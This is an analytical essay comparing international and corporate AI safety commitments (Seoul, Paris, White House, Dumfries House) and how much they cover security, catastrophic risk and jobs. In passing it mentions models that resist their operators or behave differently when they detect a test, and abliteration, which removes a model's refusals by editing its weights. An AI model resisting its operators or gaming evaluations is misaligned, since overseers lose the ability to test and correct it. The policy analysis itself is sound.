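The first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to misuse, including in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and to risks from autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could encompass" testing protocols and results. If they do this, outsiders could compare one company's test results with another's, which the Seoul procedure does not allow for, but there would still be no common view of which results are too dangerous.

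The second commitment is that everyone involved should be responsible and accountable according to their role. It contains the sternest wording in the declaration, a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. How much this adds depends on whether the authorities have any such standards. In the EU, developers must obey the AI Act anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, which did not sign and has no comparable federal law. On liability, governments only "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

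The third is to share information and build early-warning systems, though the text under that heading is weaker than the heading suggests. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting of serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The governments and companies could discuss a mechanism, decide against it, and still have done what they said.

Developers of frontier models also made promises of their own, and the wording of each deserves some attention.

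The developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. This is the clearest of their promises, and a developer would break it by releasing a model without disclosing a danger it had found. The declaration does not specify when developers must disclose this information or in how much detail.

Developers commit to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Together, these qualifiers make the commitment very hard to break. A company that has never let outsiders test its models could say that keeping them out is consistent with its existing practice. The text permits that argument, though a company might not want to make it in public.

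The developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is an advance on many older texts, which concentrate on release, because a model can do damage inside the company building it. The phrase "within their control" excludes copies that other people run. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs let anyone download the weights of some of their models, and neither company can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The examples of a fail-safe mechanism range from shutdowns to "restrictions", so a company that could only limit what a model does might claim to have one. The developers also did not agree on any circumstances in which they would have to use the mechanism.

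The developers merely "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They merely "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management, rigorous red-teaming and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They are also "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, but a company could meet that commitment for years without having such a structure in place.

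Unlike the Seoul companies, the Paris developers did not promise to hold back a dangerous model. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration as weak. The Seoul promise presumably still applies to the five companies that signed both commitments, since the Paris signatories wanted to build on existing frameworks. The other four Paris companies did not take on that promise by signing the declaration.

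### The White House Joint Commitment

Six weeks before the Paris meeting, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a national pledge in Washington, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris declaration, but Google and Meta were evidently willing to sign something about safety that autumn.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the pledge has four points about how a company supervises itself. Companies are to adopt controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. They are to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking into technical systems. Outsiders are to audit the companies, and an independent board-level committee is to review internal reports on how well the controls work.

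A recent breach at Hugging Face prompted the point about hacking. The breach had renewed public concern about safety, and OpenAI was facing a class-action lawsuit over it. The pledge is in some ways more concrete than the Paris text, because an outsider could find out whether a company has a board committee that reads these reports. But the audit requirements are broad, and if an auditor checks a company only against its own policy, the audit has the same weakness as a Seoul threshold.

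The White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump, who called the agreement "morally binding", said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers. The commission would probably be the natural agency to act against a developer that advertised its outside audits and then skipped them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the pledge was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies did.

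In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, Londono (2026) said the pledge was in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The five texts compared

| Text | Addressee | Named risks | Thresholds | Outside checking | Consequence of breach |
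|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems; none signed at publication | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harm to infrastructure, self-copying models, bias, disinformation | None | Developers should use independent testing; they can report to the OECD | None |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Mainly the governments that signed; developers receive encouragement | Cyber-security, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | None | None | None |
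| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen companies at first, more later | "Severe risks", which each company specifies | Each company sets its own | As appropriate; companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | None stated; a company that changes its approach must explain why in public |
| Paris declaration (November 2026) | Nine states and nine companies | Misuse, including cyber and CBRN; autonomy, misalignment and loss of control | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | None |
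| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026, national) | Six companies | Models that hack into systems; misalignment | None reported | Independent audits | No enforcement announced; "morally binding" |

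## Which risks the texts cover and which they omit

The complaint about non-binding guidance is that it covers the security of AI systems but neglects economic disruption and catastrophic risk. Someone who had read only the cyber-security agencies' guidelines would probably agree, but the Seoul commitments clearly address catastrophic risk. Researchers have tried to settle such questions by counting the topics that many documents cover, though neither of the two counts below is limited to international guidance.

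### A count of a thousand documents

The larger count is a joint project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that maintains the AGORA database. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the method on more than 950 documents. The current version covers more than 1,000 laws, standards and other texts in the database as of 23 March 2026.

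A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A 1 means the risk does not appear, a 2 means it gets a few sentences with no specific measures, and a 3 means the document sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. A document scores above 1 only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a law that creates an AI oversight board scores 1 for "governance failure" unless it describes how such oversight might fail. The researchers chose the model after comparing several models with expert reviewers on six documents. That is a small sample, and a fuller check of the model's reliability is still under way.

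The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that more documents covered AI system security than almost any other risk. The rest of the top five were governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered risks were the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

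This seems to support the first two claims well, but most of the documents are American, most of those are federal, and many are bills that never became law. The MIT researchers warn against treating the results as representative of AI governance worldwide. They also found that the model tended to mark a document as covering a risk when it only contained governance language. That error would overstate coverage of the neglected risks, so it cannot explain why the economic ones rank low.

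*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for the 684 US federal documents in the collection that had major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The figures for the risks closest to the complaint are below.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security | 332 (49%) | 73 |
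| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 (2%) | 0 |

System security is by far the most commonly mentioned risk, but fewer than a quarter of the documents that mention it go into detail, compared with 43% of those that mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Among catastrophic risks, American officials and legislators write fairly often about people using AI to do great damage, but rarely about AI that works against the people running it. They mention that second risk about as often as inequality and bad jobs.

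Hung and colleagues urge caution about the economic figures because AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to everyone, such as those on unemployment insurance or monopolies, which would matter a great deal if AI put many people out of work. The same caution applies to finance. A panel of 272 experts rated the finance and insurance sector "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention the sector. But banks already have to follow many rules that don't mention AI. The counts therefore measure how much AI documents cover a risk, and other laws may still address the risks those documents neglect.

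### A scoring of 21 instruments

In a smaller exercise in April 2026, one analyst scored 21 instruments on how they covered 29 risks. The instruments included the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For each risk, the analyst gave an instrument 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with some means of enforcement.

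The average score was 0.64, between no mention of a risk and a mention. Among eight groups of risks, alignment and control (keeping AI systems to human intentions) scored highest, at 1.04. Security and conflict scored 0.73, long-term and existential risks 0.67, and economic and systemic risks lowest, at 0.30. When the analyst combined the scores by group of risks, only 2% of the results reached 3, almost all of them from two EU laws. The low average partly reflects how many of the 21 texts are voluntary, since a text that nobody can enforce can hardly score above 2.

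In both counts, economic risks get very little attention. Security ranks first in one count but third in the other, where the control of AI systems ranks first. Federal documents seldom discuss that topic.

Some of this disagreement is only about labels. The category at the top of the MIT list has a similar name to the analyst's but covers a different subject, attacks on AI systems. The analyst's category combines security with conflict, so it probably includes weapons and war. Its closest match in the federal figures is the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which ranks tenth of 24 by number of mentions. The subject therefore ranks in the upper middle of both lists.

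The choice of documents probably explains much of the remaining difference. National security comes up in 415 of the 684 federal documents, and people who write about defence tend to worry about their systems being hacked. The analyst chose instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and included company policies meant mainly to address severe risks. Anthropic's and DeepMind's frameworks both scored 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict. On economic and systemic risks, they scored 0.3 and 0.

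The published averages allow a partial correction for this. Without those two company frameworks, the average for alignment and control falls from 1.04 to 0.91, the average for security and conflict falls from 0.73 to 0.56, and the economic average rises from 0.30 to 0.32. The order stays the same, but the gap between the top and bottom groups shrinks by about a fifth. The remaining 19 instruments still include the AI Act and OpenAI's framework, so these averages don't measure international soft law alone.

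### The international texts by themselves

The main international texts are few enough to compare directly. The table covers seven of them and records what each asks, and of whom.

| Text | Security of AI systems | Catastrophic risk | Jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | General principle | Only as "unreasonable" risk or undue harm | Governments should prepare for changes in work |
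| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | General principle | Only in general terms; people should make life-and-death decisions | Governments should help displaced workers and curb monopolies |
| Agencies' security guidelines (2023) | Detailed measures for developers | A paper in the reading list | Nothing |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Measures for developers | Named; developers should test for it and reduce it | Developers should support training for the public, including workers |
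| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Cyber-security named as a field of concern | Named; governments encourage developers to test | Employment named as a field that already uses AI |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Measures for developers | Companies set limits for "severe risks" | Research on "societal risks", without mention of jobs |
| Paris declaration (November 2026) | Developers acknowledge that users can remove safeguards | Named; developers disclose risks and keep a means of shutdown | None of the three joint commitments concerns it |

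Three of the seven texts ask developers for specific security measures, and three ask for specific measures against catastrophic risk. Security takes up more pages because the agencies' guidance is much longer than any of the summit texts. Still, governments did not overlook catastrophic risk, since four of the seven texts were written largely because of it.

### Naming a risk and setting a limit

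A government can "cover" a danger in several ways. It can say that the danger exists, ask companies to test for it, ask each company to decide how much is too much, or set one limit for everybody. Suppose a government announced that alcohol makes drivers dangerous, and asked every driver to choose a personal blood-alcohol limit and publish the reasons for it. That government would have addressed drink-driving, but most people would still say the country had no drink-driving limit.

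At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that AI could pose catastrophic risks, and in the Hiroshima code they asked developers to check for them. At Seoul, companies agreed to set limits on these risks and stay within them, with each company choosing its own limits. None of the seven texts contains limits set by governments, although many governments promised at Seoul to work on them.

A shared limit could be simple. For instance, governments could agree that no company should release a model if people with a biology degree do much better with it than without it at a laboratory task that stands in for making a virus. Governments would have to define "much better" and choose the task, and they might get both wrong the first time. But two companies with the same test result would then get the same answer on whether to release their models, which is not guaranteed now.

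Loss of control is further behind than misuse in this respect. With weapons, evaluators can at least measure how much a model helps. It is harder to say what result would show that a model is too likely to resist its operators, especially since the agencies themselves warn that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Who has to deal with the economy

Two of the oldest texts address economic disruption, contrary to the claim that the guidance neglects it. The OECD wants governments to give people the skills to work with AI and to seek a fair transition for workers, through training throughout their working lives, support for those who lose their jobs, and access to new ones. It also wants governments to promote the responsible use of AI at work, with attention to workers' safety and job quality, and to try to ensure that the benefits are widely shared.

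UNESCO goes into more detail in its chapter on the economy and labour. It asks member states to assess how AI is affecting their labour markets, particularly in countries whose economies depend heavily on manual work. It also asks them to work with companies and unions on retraining, look for ways to keep staff on during the transition, and explore a safety net for people who cannot retrain. It suggests considering new forms of taxation. Finally, it asks states to stop companies from abusing a dominant position in AI, whether in data, research or the market.

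The Paris summit statement of February 2025, signed by 58 countries, also addresses jobs and market concentration, and proposes a network of observatories to study how AI affects work. Governments have therefore discussed AI's economic effects together at least three times.

These passages all give the work to governments. If the letter-drafting tool works well, the hospital that buys it will need fewer medical secretaries. Under the OECD's and UNESCO's recommendations, the government should offer the displaced secretaries training, pay them something in the meantime, and have someone study how many others are in the same position. The firm that sold the tool and the company that trained the model have almost nothing to do.

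The few provisions that bear on job loss are weak. The OECD asks all AI actors, including companies, to respect internationally recognised labour rights, manage risks to those rights, and pursue good outcomes such as less economic inequality. Labour rights protect people in their work, for example when software monitors them or ranks them for dismissal, but they rarely give anyone a right to keep a job that a machine can do. The G7's request that developers support training for workers addresses job loss more directly, but a developer could meet it by offering a free online course on writing prompts.

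Governments could have asked developers to publish estimates of which occupations their next models are likely to affect, give employment ministries some months' warning, or let outside economists study anonymised records of how customers use the models. They could also have asked large model hosts to report how many hospitals depend on them. These measures would not require developers to save jobs, but none of the seven texts includes them.

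### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text, the ten Dumfries House Principles, does include economic questions for companies. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, then worked out the text with the participants in confidence and published it on 4 December 2026 at a reception in Buckingham Palace.

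It is not clear that any company has signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relies on a BBC report to call Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the document lists no signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes people from those companies and from Amazon as participants who contributed to the work. In it, George Osborne of OpenAI said that the company welcomed the principles, which is less than a promise to follow them. The foundation's account is the most direct, so it seems safer to say that the companies helped to write the principles than that they signed them.

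Four of the ten bear on the economy or on power. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives their headline wording: the benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly, power should not be unaccountable, and AI "can and should" expand both fulfilling work and education for the young and disadvantaged. According to Faisal, the details add that AI should protect entry-level jobs for young people, and that no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through it. The burdens to be shared include the energy, water and land that AI uses.

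That goes further on the economy than any request to frontier developers in the summit texts. But the request is vague. The phrase "can and should" combines a prediction with a duty, and a company that believes the prediction may feel it has already done its part. Typing a hospital's letters is the kind of entry-level job the principles would protect, but the letter firm could reply that its tool frees doctors for more fulfilling work with patients. Both the firm and a secretary who had lost her job could cite the principles in their own favour, and Thesis9 notes that no body exists to check whether companies follow them.

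The principles are more specific about human involvement in decisions. Faisal reports that a human must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or freedom. Thesis9 adds that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI contributes to the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice and education. A hospital that let software refuse treatment with no human involved would clearly violate these principles.

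The foundation and its participants named catastrophic risk but went no further. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival. The corresponding headline principle is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". This does not specify what a prudent developer would refuse to do, so a developer can agree with it without limiting what it trains.

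The principles also may not count as international guidance, because a private foundation published them and no government has adopted them, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the reception. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ditchley offers them as values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their choices. They might still be useful for that, but they don't fill the economic gap, because a company cannot tell from them what it should do differently about jobs.

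### How much of the claim survives

The claim about security is true of the cyber-security agencies' guidance and of American federal documents, but much less true of international guidance as a whole. It is easy to overgeneralize from the agencies' texts because they are the longest and most practical, and a company looking for advice it can use immediately will find them first.

Since 2023, governments have named catastrophic risks in nearly every text they wrote for frontier developers, so the claim that the texts omit these risks is false. At the Seoul summit, they also got developers to promise to hold back any model that is too dangerous. But governments have never agreed on how dangerous a model must be for developers to hold it back.

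The economic claim holds up best, with the correction that governments have written a fair amount about jobs. Some of it is sensible, but they addressed it to themselves. Under international guidance, a developer whose product puts people out of work should respect labour rights, perhaps pay for some training, and leave the rest to the state.

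## Why the scope is drawn this way

Five explanations are common for why international guidance asks more of developers on security than on jobs: officials write only about what they are responsible for, states agree only on what none of them opposes, texts ask for what somebody can check, companies steer governments away from discussing market power, and security failures are more urgent. All five could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about when the scope should change. It did change in the autumn of 2026.

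### Who writes the text

What each organisation's guidance covers seems to depend largely on its mandate. The OECD and UNESCO have broad remits, and both deal with work. The cyber-security agencies leave it out, as they have no authority over employment policy and probably employ few people who understand it.

The G7's structure encourages this scope. In *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, the journalist 春夏冬 (2026) lists the four existing groups through which its members could co-ordinate on frontier AI. One deals with digital technology, one brings together national cyber-security agencies, one consists of cyber experts from financial authorities, and one comes under the foreign ministries. None belongs to labour ministries. Even the financial experts, whose employers worry about bank failures, concentrated on cyber-security in their statement on AI (HM Treasury, 2025).

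A limited mandate is a poor explanation for the scope of what heads of government sign, because they can call in any ministry. At their June 2026 summit, the G7 leaders said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cyber-security experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Yet none of the joint commitments in the Paris declaration of November 2026 concerns jobs, although leaders could presumably have extended a mandate then, as they could in June.

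### What states can agree on

If every state can block a text, it will contain only what none of them opposes, and inviting more countries will make it weaker. According to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think-tank CSIS, consensus was much harder to reach at the Paris summit in February 2025 because France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Britain had limited its 2023 summit to 100 people representing 30 countries.

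The table compares the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) with the declaration of the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | AI should improve labour markets; observatories should study its effects on jobs | Training and AI literacy; voluntary principles on reskilling |
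| Market power | Avoiding market concentration is part of one of six priorities | Cheaper and wider access to AI, with nothing on concentration |
| Safety | One short paragraph, which praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promises more work on information integrity and transparency | Security of AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions |
| Inclusion | Digital divides, help for developing countries, gender equality, linguistic diversity | Affordable access and benefits for "all sections of society" |

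The United States and the UK did not sign the Paris summit declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. The Law Gazette noted that the US government declined to explain its decision, so its reasons have to be inferred from press reports and a speech in which Vice-President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think-tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a *Times* report that the Americans wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI, or the United Nations. CSIS adds that they reportedly disliked the passages on inclusivity and diversity.

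The final statement has nothing on existential risk but plenty on the environment and the UN, so the Americans got only one of their three reported demands. American pressure may not explain even that omission, because the French hosts had little interest in existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that, from the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates it could be dismissed as science fiction.

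The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, including one on cyber-security.

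France could have removed the passages on inclusion and added some on security, and perhaps gained both signatures. It seems not to have tried very hard, at least at the end. A draft that EU officials circulated three days before the summit, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is almost the same as the final text. The main change was in a sentence about other forums that discuss AI governance. The hosts kept their broad text and lost two important signatories. (The published list has 58 entries for countries, but Estonia appears twice, which may be why some counts give 57.)

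In Paris, governments also discussed a separate statement on labour. It encouraged safeguards to share productivity gains fairly, protect workers' rights and prevent bias in hiring, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. States were able to write about labour, but the US and the UK, which host many of the leading developers, did not sign this statement either.

By contrast, the Indian government lists 87 countries as endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, the UK, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. The declaration does not mention the UN, diversity or existential risk, and it treats energy mainly as a matter of efficiency. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear, and "voluntary" appears ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted the absence of concrete commitments.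 MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) took the American signature as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation.

The final declaration's scope is what one would expect if India had removed whatever the Americans disliked in Paris, but there is no public account of who asked for what. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft from eight days before the summit, already has nearly the final wording, so any bargaining over scope probably took place earlier.

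Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. The declaration is no clearer on global governance than the Paris one Britain had rejected a year earlier, and it has even less on national security. Either British priorities had changed, or the reasons the government gave in Paris were incomplete.

The need for consensus seems to explain the weakness of states' commitments better than their choice of subjects. The New Delhi declaration covers seven themes, from scientific research to energy, but imposes almost no duties under any of them. A state can often accept a subject it dislikes if the text requires nothing of it.

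### What somebody can check

The analyst who scored 21 governance instruments preferred a different explanation, that governments write about the risks for which tools already exist. On this view, testing and documentation are easy to write into a text because developers already do both. Addressing job losses would need joint action by labour ministries, schools and welfare systems, which have no established way of dealing with harm from AI.

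Auditing a developer for its effect on employment would be difficult. Suppose a hospital has twelve medical secretaries when it buys the letter-drafting tool, and seven two years later. Two have retired, the hospital's budget has fallen, and another company's software now handles telephone bookings. An auditor could not say with confidence how many of the five jobs were lost because of the firm that sells the tool, let alone because of the company whose model that firm rents. Working out that company's effect on wages across a country would be much harder. By contrast, an auditor can check in an afternoon whether two people must approve access to the model's weights.

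But this explains only why there are no limits on economic harm. Governments could still ask developers for information without deciding how many lost jobs are too many. They could also pay for better tools, as the Paris signatories proposed to do with their observatories. Some of the tools may be missing because no text has ever included a call for them.

Governments have also written guidance on things nobody can measure well. The G7 asked developers not to undermine democratic values. There is no accepted test for that, or for whether a model would resist its operators.

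### What companies want

ASIS's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir among the contributors to the 2023 security guidelines. All six sell AI or services built on it. A suspicious reader would expect them to welcome advice on protecting their property and to resist clauses on market power.

Companies have had plenty of access to the G7 since then. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and six smaller firms were due at a G7 working lunch in June 2026. Eight of the nine companies later appeared on the first list of signatories to the November declaration. The lunch invitations may explain why a maker of video avatars signed a text about frontier models. The G7's technology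 trade associations also presented joint recommendations the day before the digital ministers met in May 2026. techUK's *TECH7 2026 Joint Statement* (2026) describes the purpose of their alliance as ensuring that the industry is "at the G7 table".

The companies' participation does not prove that they influenced the scope. Agencies writing about language model security need to talk to people who run the models, and the companies may have supplied facts without changing the scope. To show influence, someone would have to compare drafts from before and after the companies commented, or find a clause that an official dropped at their request. The guidelines also contain advice that costs suppliers money, such as giving customers audit logs for free.

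The pattern across texts is suggestive but not conclusive. UNESCO's member states wrote about monopolies in a text that companies did not sign, and the November 2026 declaration, which companies did sign, does not address the subject. But Hugging Face is listed as a signatory to the 2025 Paris statement, which names market concentration as a problem. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that in May 2026, straight after hearing from the trade associations, the G7 digital ministers welcomed work on competition in the inputs to AI. Companies also disagree among themselves. A small developer that rents computing power from a much larger company may welcome government scrutiny of that company.

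Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more general reason to doubt that companies dictate the scope. He studied public documents and attended UN and other debates, and concluded that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation of these soft-law texts, even when companies and campaigners take part. Governments could still anticipate what companies would refuse to sign, which would not show up in the negotiations.

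### What is already going wrong

Politicians tend to explain the scope as a matter of urgency. A government that has just dealt with a break-in will naturally want guidance to address break-ins. President Macron warned in November 2026 of "real risks" to security, and Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists his priorities as independent public assessments of models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

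Urgency may decide the scope, but leaders' sense of what is urgent evidently depends on more than the danger itself. A subject can become urgent after something goes wrong, as when the breach at Hugging Face prompted the clause on hacking in the White House pledge of September 2026. At Bletchley in 2023, however, governments wrote about catastrophic harm because of what future models might do. Fifteen months later in Paris, they gave safety one paragraph, although models had become more capable.

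### What changed in the autumn of 2026

The G7 digital ministers provide a useful comparison because they met twice in five months. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness* reports that their May declaration highlighted concern about cyber-security, biological threats and malicious use. 春夏冬 reports that the French chair's statement of 20 October also covered unintended behaviour by AI models that could lead to loss of control. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. They also considered setting up a high-level group to co-ordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, but did not decide to create one.

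Other governments were taking a similar approach. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems on 21 September, and that France did not sign. The UN Security Council met to discuss AI two days later. In November, France hosted the declaration that named loss of control among the main risks.

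Mandates cannot explain this change, since the digital ministers had the same responsibilities in October as in May. Mandates are a better explanation for what was left out. None of the G7's four channels is for labour, and the November declaration does not cover jobs.

The guidance includes loss of control even though nobody has a reliable test for it. If the available tools had determined the scope, the subject would have been added late or not at all. However, the developers' firmest promise on the subject was to have a means of shutting models down, which an inspector could check. The lack of a test may have limited what governments asked for without keeping the subject out.

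The companies' behaviour can be explained in more than one way. They signed a declaration about losing control of their own products, which seems odd if they write such texts to suit themselves. But the declaration contains no limit that would stop a release, so they gave up little by signing.

Some evidence suggests that the need for consensus shapes the scope. Nine states signed in November, compared with 87 in New Delhi, and the smaller group agreed on more specific promises. The United States took part in the discussion but did not sign, so any objections it had could not block the text. The October statement is weaker evidence because it was the chair's own and did not need every minister's signature.

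Urgency is probably the main reason for the scope. Macron hosted both the February 2025 summit and the November 2026 meeting, but the place of safety in the two texts is very different. Anthropic's Mythos models and the breach at Hugging Face came between them. However, the second meeting also had a shorter guest list, and France didn't use it to announce €109 billion of AI investment, as it had the first. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the incidents.

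The labour market assessment that G7 leaders requested in June could provide a better test. If it finds serious job losses and the leaders use their next declaration to ask developers to address them, urgency will look like the main reason for the scope. If it finds serious losses and the leaders still sign a text about cyberattacks, mandate or company interest will look more important than it does now.

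### Is a narrow scope a fault?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks a narrow scope is an advantage. In his RUSI article, written shortly after the 2025 Paris summit, he argued that it would be a mistake for the next summit to combine extreme risks with AI acceleration, inclusion and social harms. He thought combining them would make each subject harder to address, cause quarrels between people with different priorities, and weaken the result. He also thought the United States would accept a tight focus on the most advanced models more readily than rules that applied across society.

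The New Delhi text supports his worry about breadth, because a developer can read all seven themes without finding anything it has to do. The letter firm, by contrast, could start applying the 2023 security guidelines right away.

Others welcomed the wider agenda. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green praised the move away from Bletchley's focus on existential threats, although they criticized the summit in other ways. A supporter of broad texts could add that a narrow scope doesn't guarantee demanding requirements, since the Bletchley Declaration concentrated on frontier models and still required almost nothing of their developers.

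A further defence is that economic policy belongs to legislatures. Retraining, unemployment benefits and taxes cost money and create winners and losers. Voters can remove a parliament that handles them badly, but they cannot remove a cyber-security agency or a group of ministers who met for a day in Paris. This is a strong argument against international guidance on how countries should tax AI, but a weaker one against requesting information from developers, because a parliament can't plan for job losses that only developers can foresee. Such a request would also leave every decision about taxes and benefits with legislatures.

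Critics worry most that narrow guidance will seem to cover more than it does. The analyst who scored the 21 instruments argued that companies' safety frameworks are so visibly strong on technical risks that they misleadingly seem to cover the rest. Government texts could mislead in the same way. A minister who has signed a declaration on "AI safety" may feel that AI has been dealt with, and a newspaper reader may assume that someone at the meeting considered AI's effect on jobs.

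Defenders can reply that a text is not to blame for what people imagine is in it, particularly when its authors state its limits. This defence works for the cyber-security agencies' guidelines, because the agencies said that safety and fairness tests were out of scope and readers use the document as a manual. It is weaker for summit declarations, because most people learn about them from headlines and a photograph of the signatories, and their authors seldom list what they left out.

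Defenders could also suggest a separate text on work, written by labour ministries. This seems the most sensible arrangement because it would keep the security guidance usable and leave the economic questions to people who understand them. Critics would point out that governments tried something similar in Paris in 2025, and the US and the UK did not sign. A separate text is also easier to ignore than a paragraph in the main one. But a paragraph on work in the main text might have kept the same two governments out of the security commitments as well, without making a medical secretary in London any better off.

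## The case that guidance changes what developers do

The scope of a text matters only if developers act on it. President Macron evidently expects them to, even though the declaration from the Paris meeting of November 2026 has no penalty clause. After the meeting he wrote, in a post that Stanciuc reproduces, that he wanted AI to bring progress for all, with safety guaranteed by everyone's commitment.

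Company leaders have also supported such pledges. After signing the White House commitment in September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said developers were "moving together as one" and saw no conflict between innovation and safety, Duball reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI had "very real risks" and everyone needed to work together to win the AI race safely.

The OECD claims less for its own Recommendation, which it calls a political commitment. Its AI website published a stronger argument, *Soft law 2.0*, but this is a guest article from a research project at Arizona State University, with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views.

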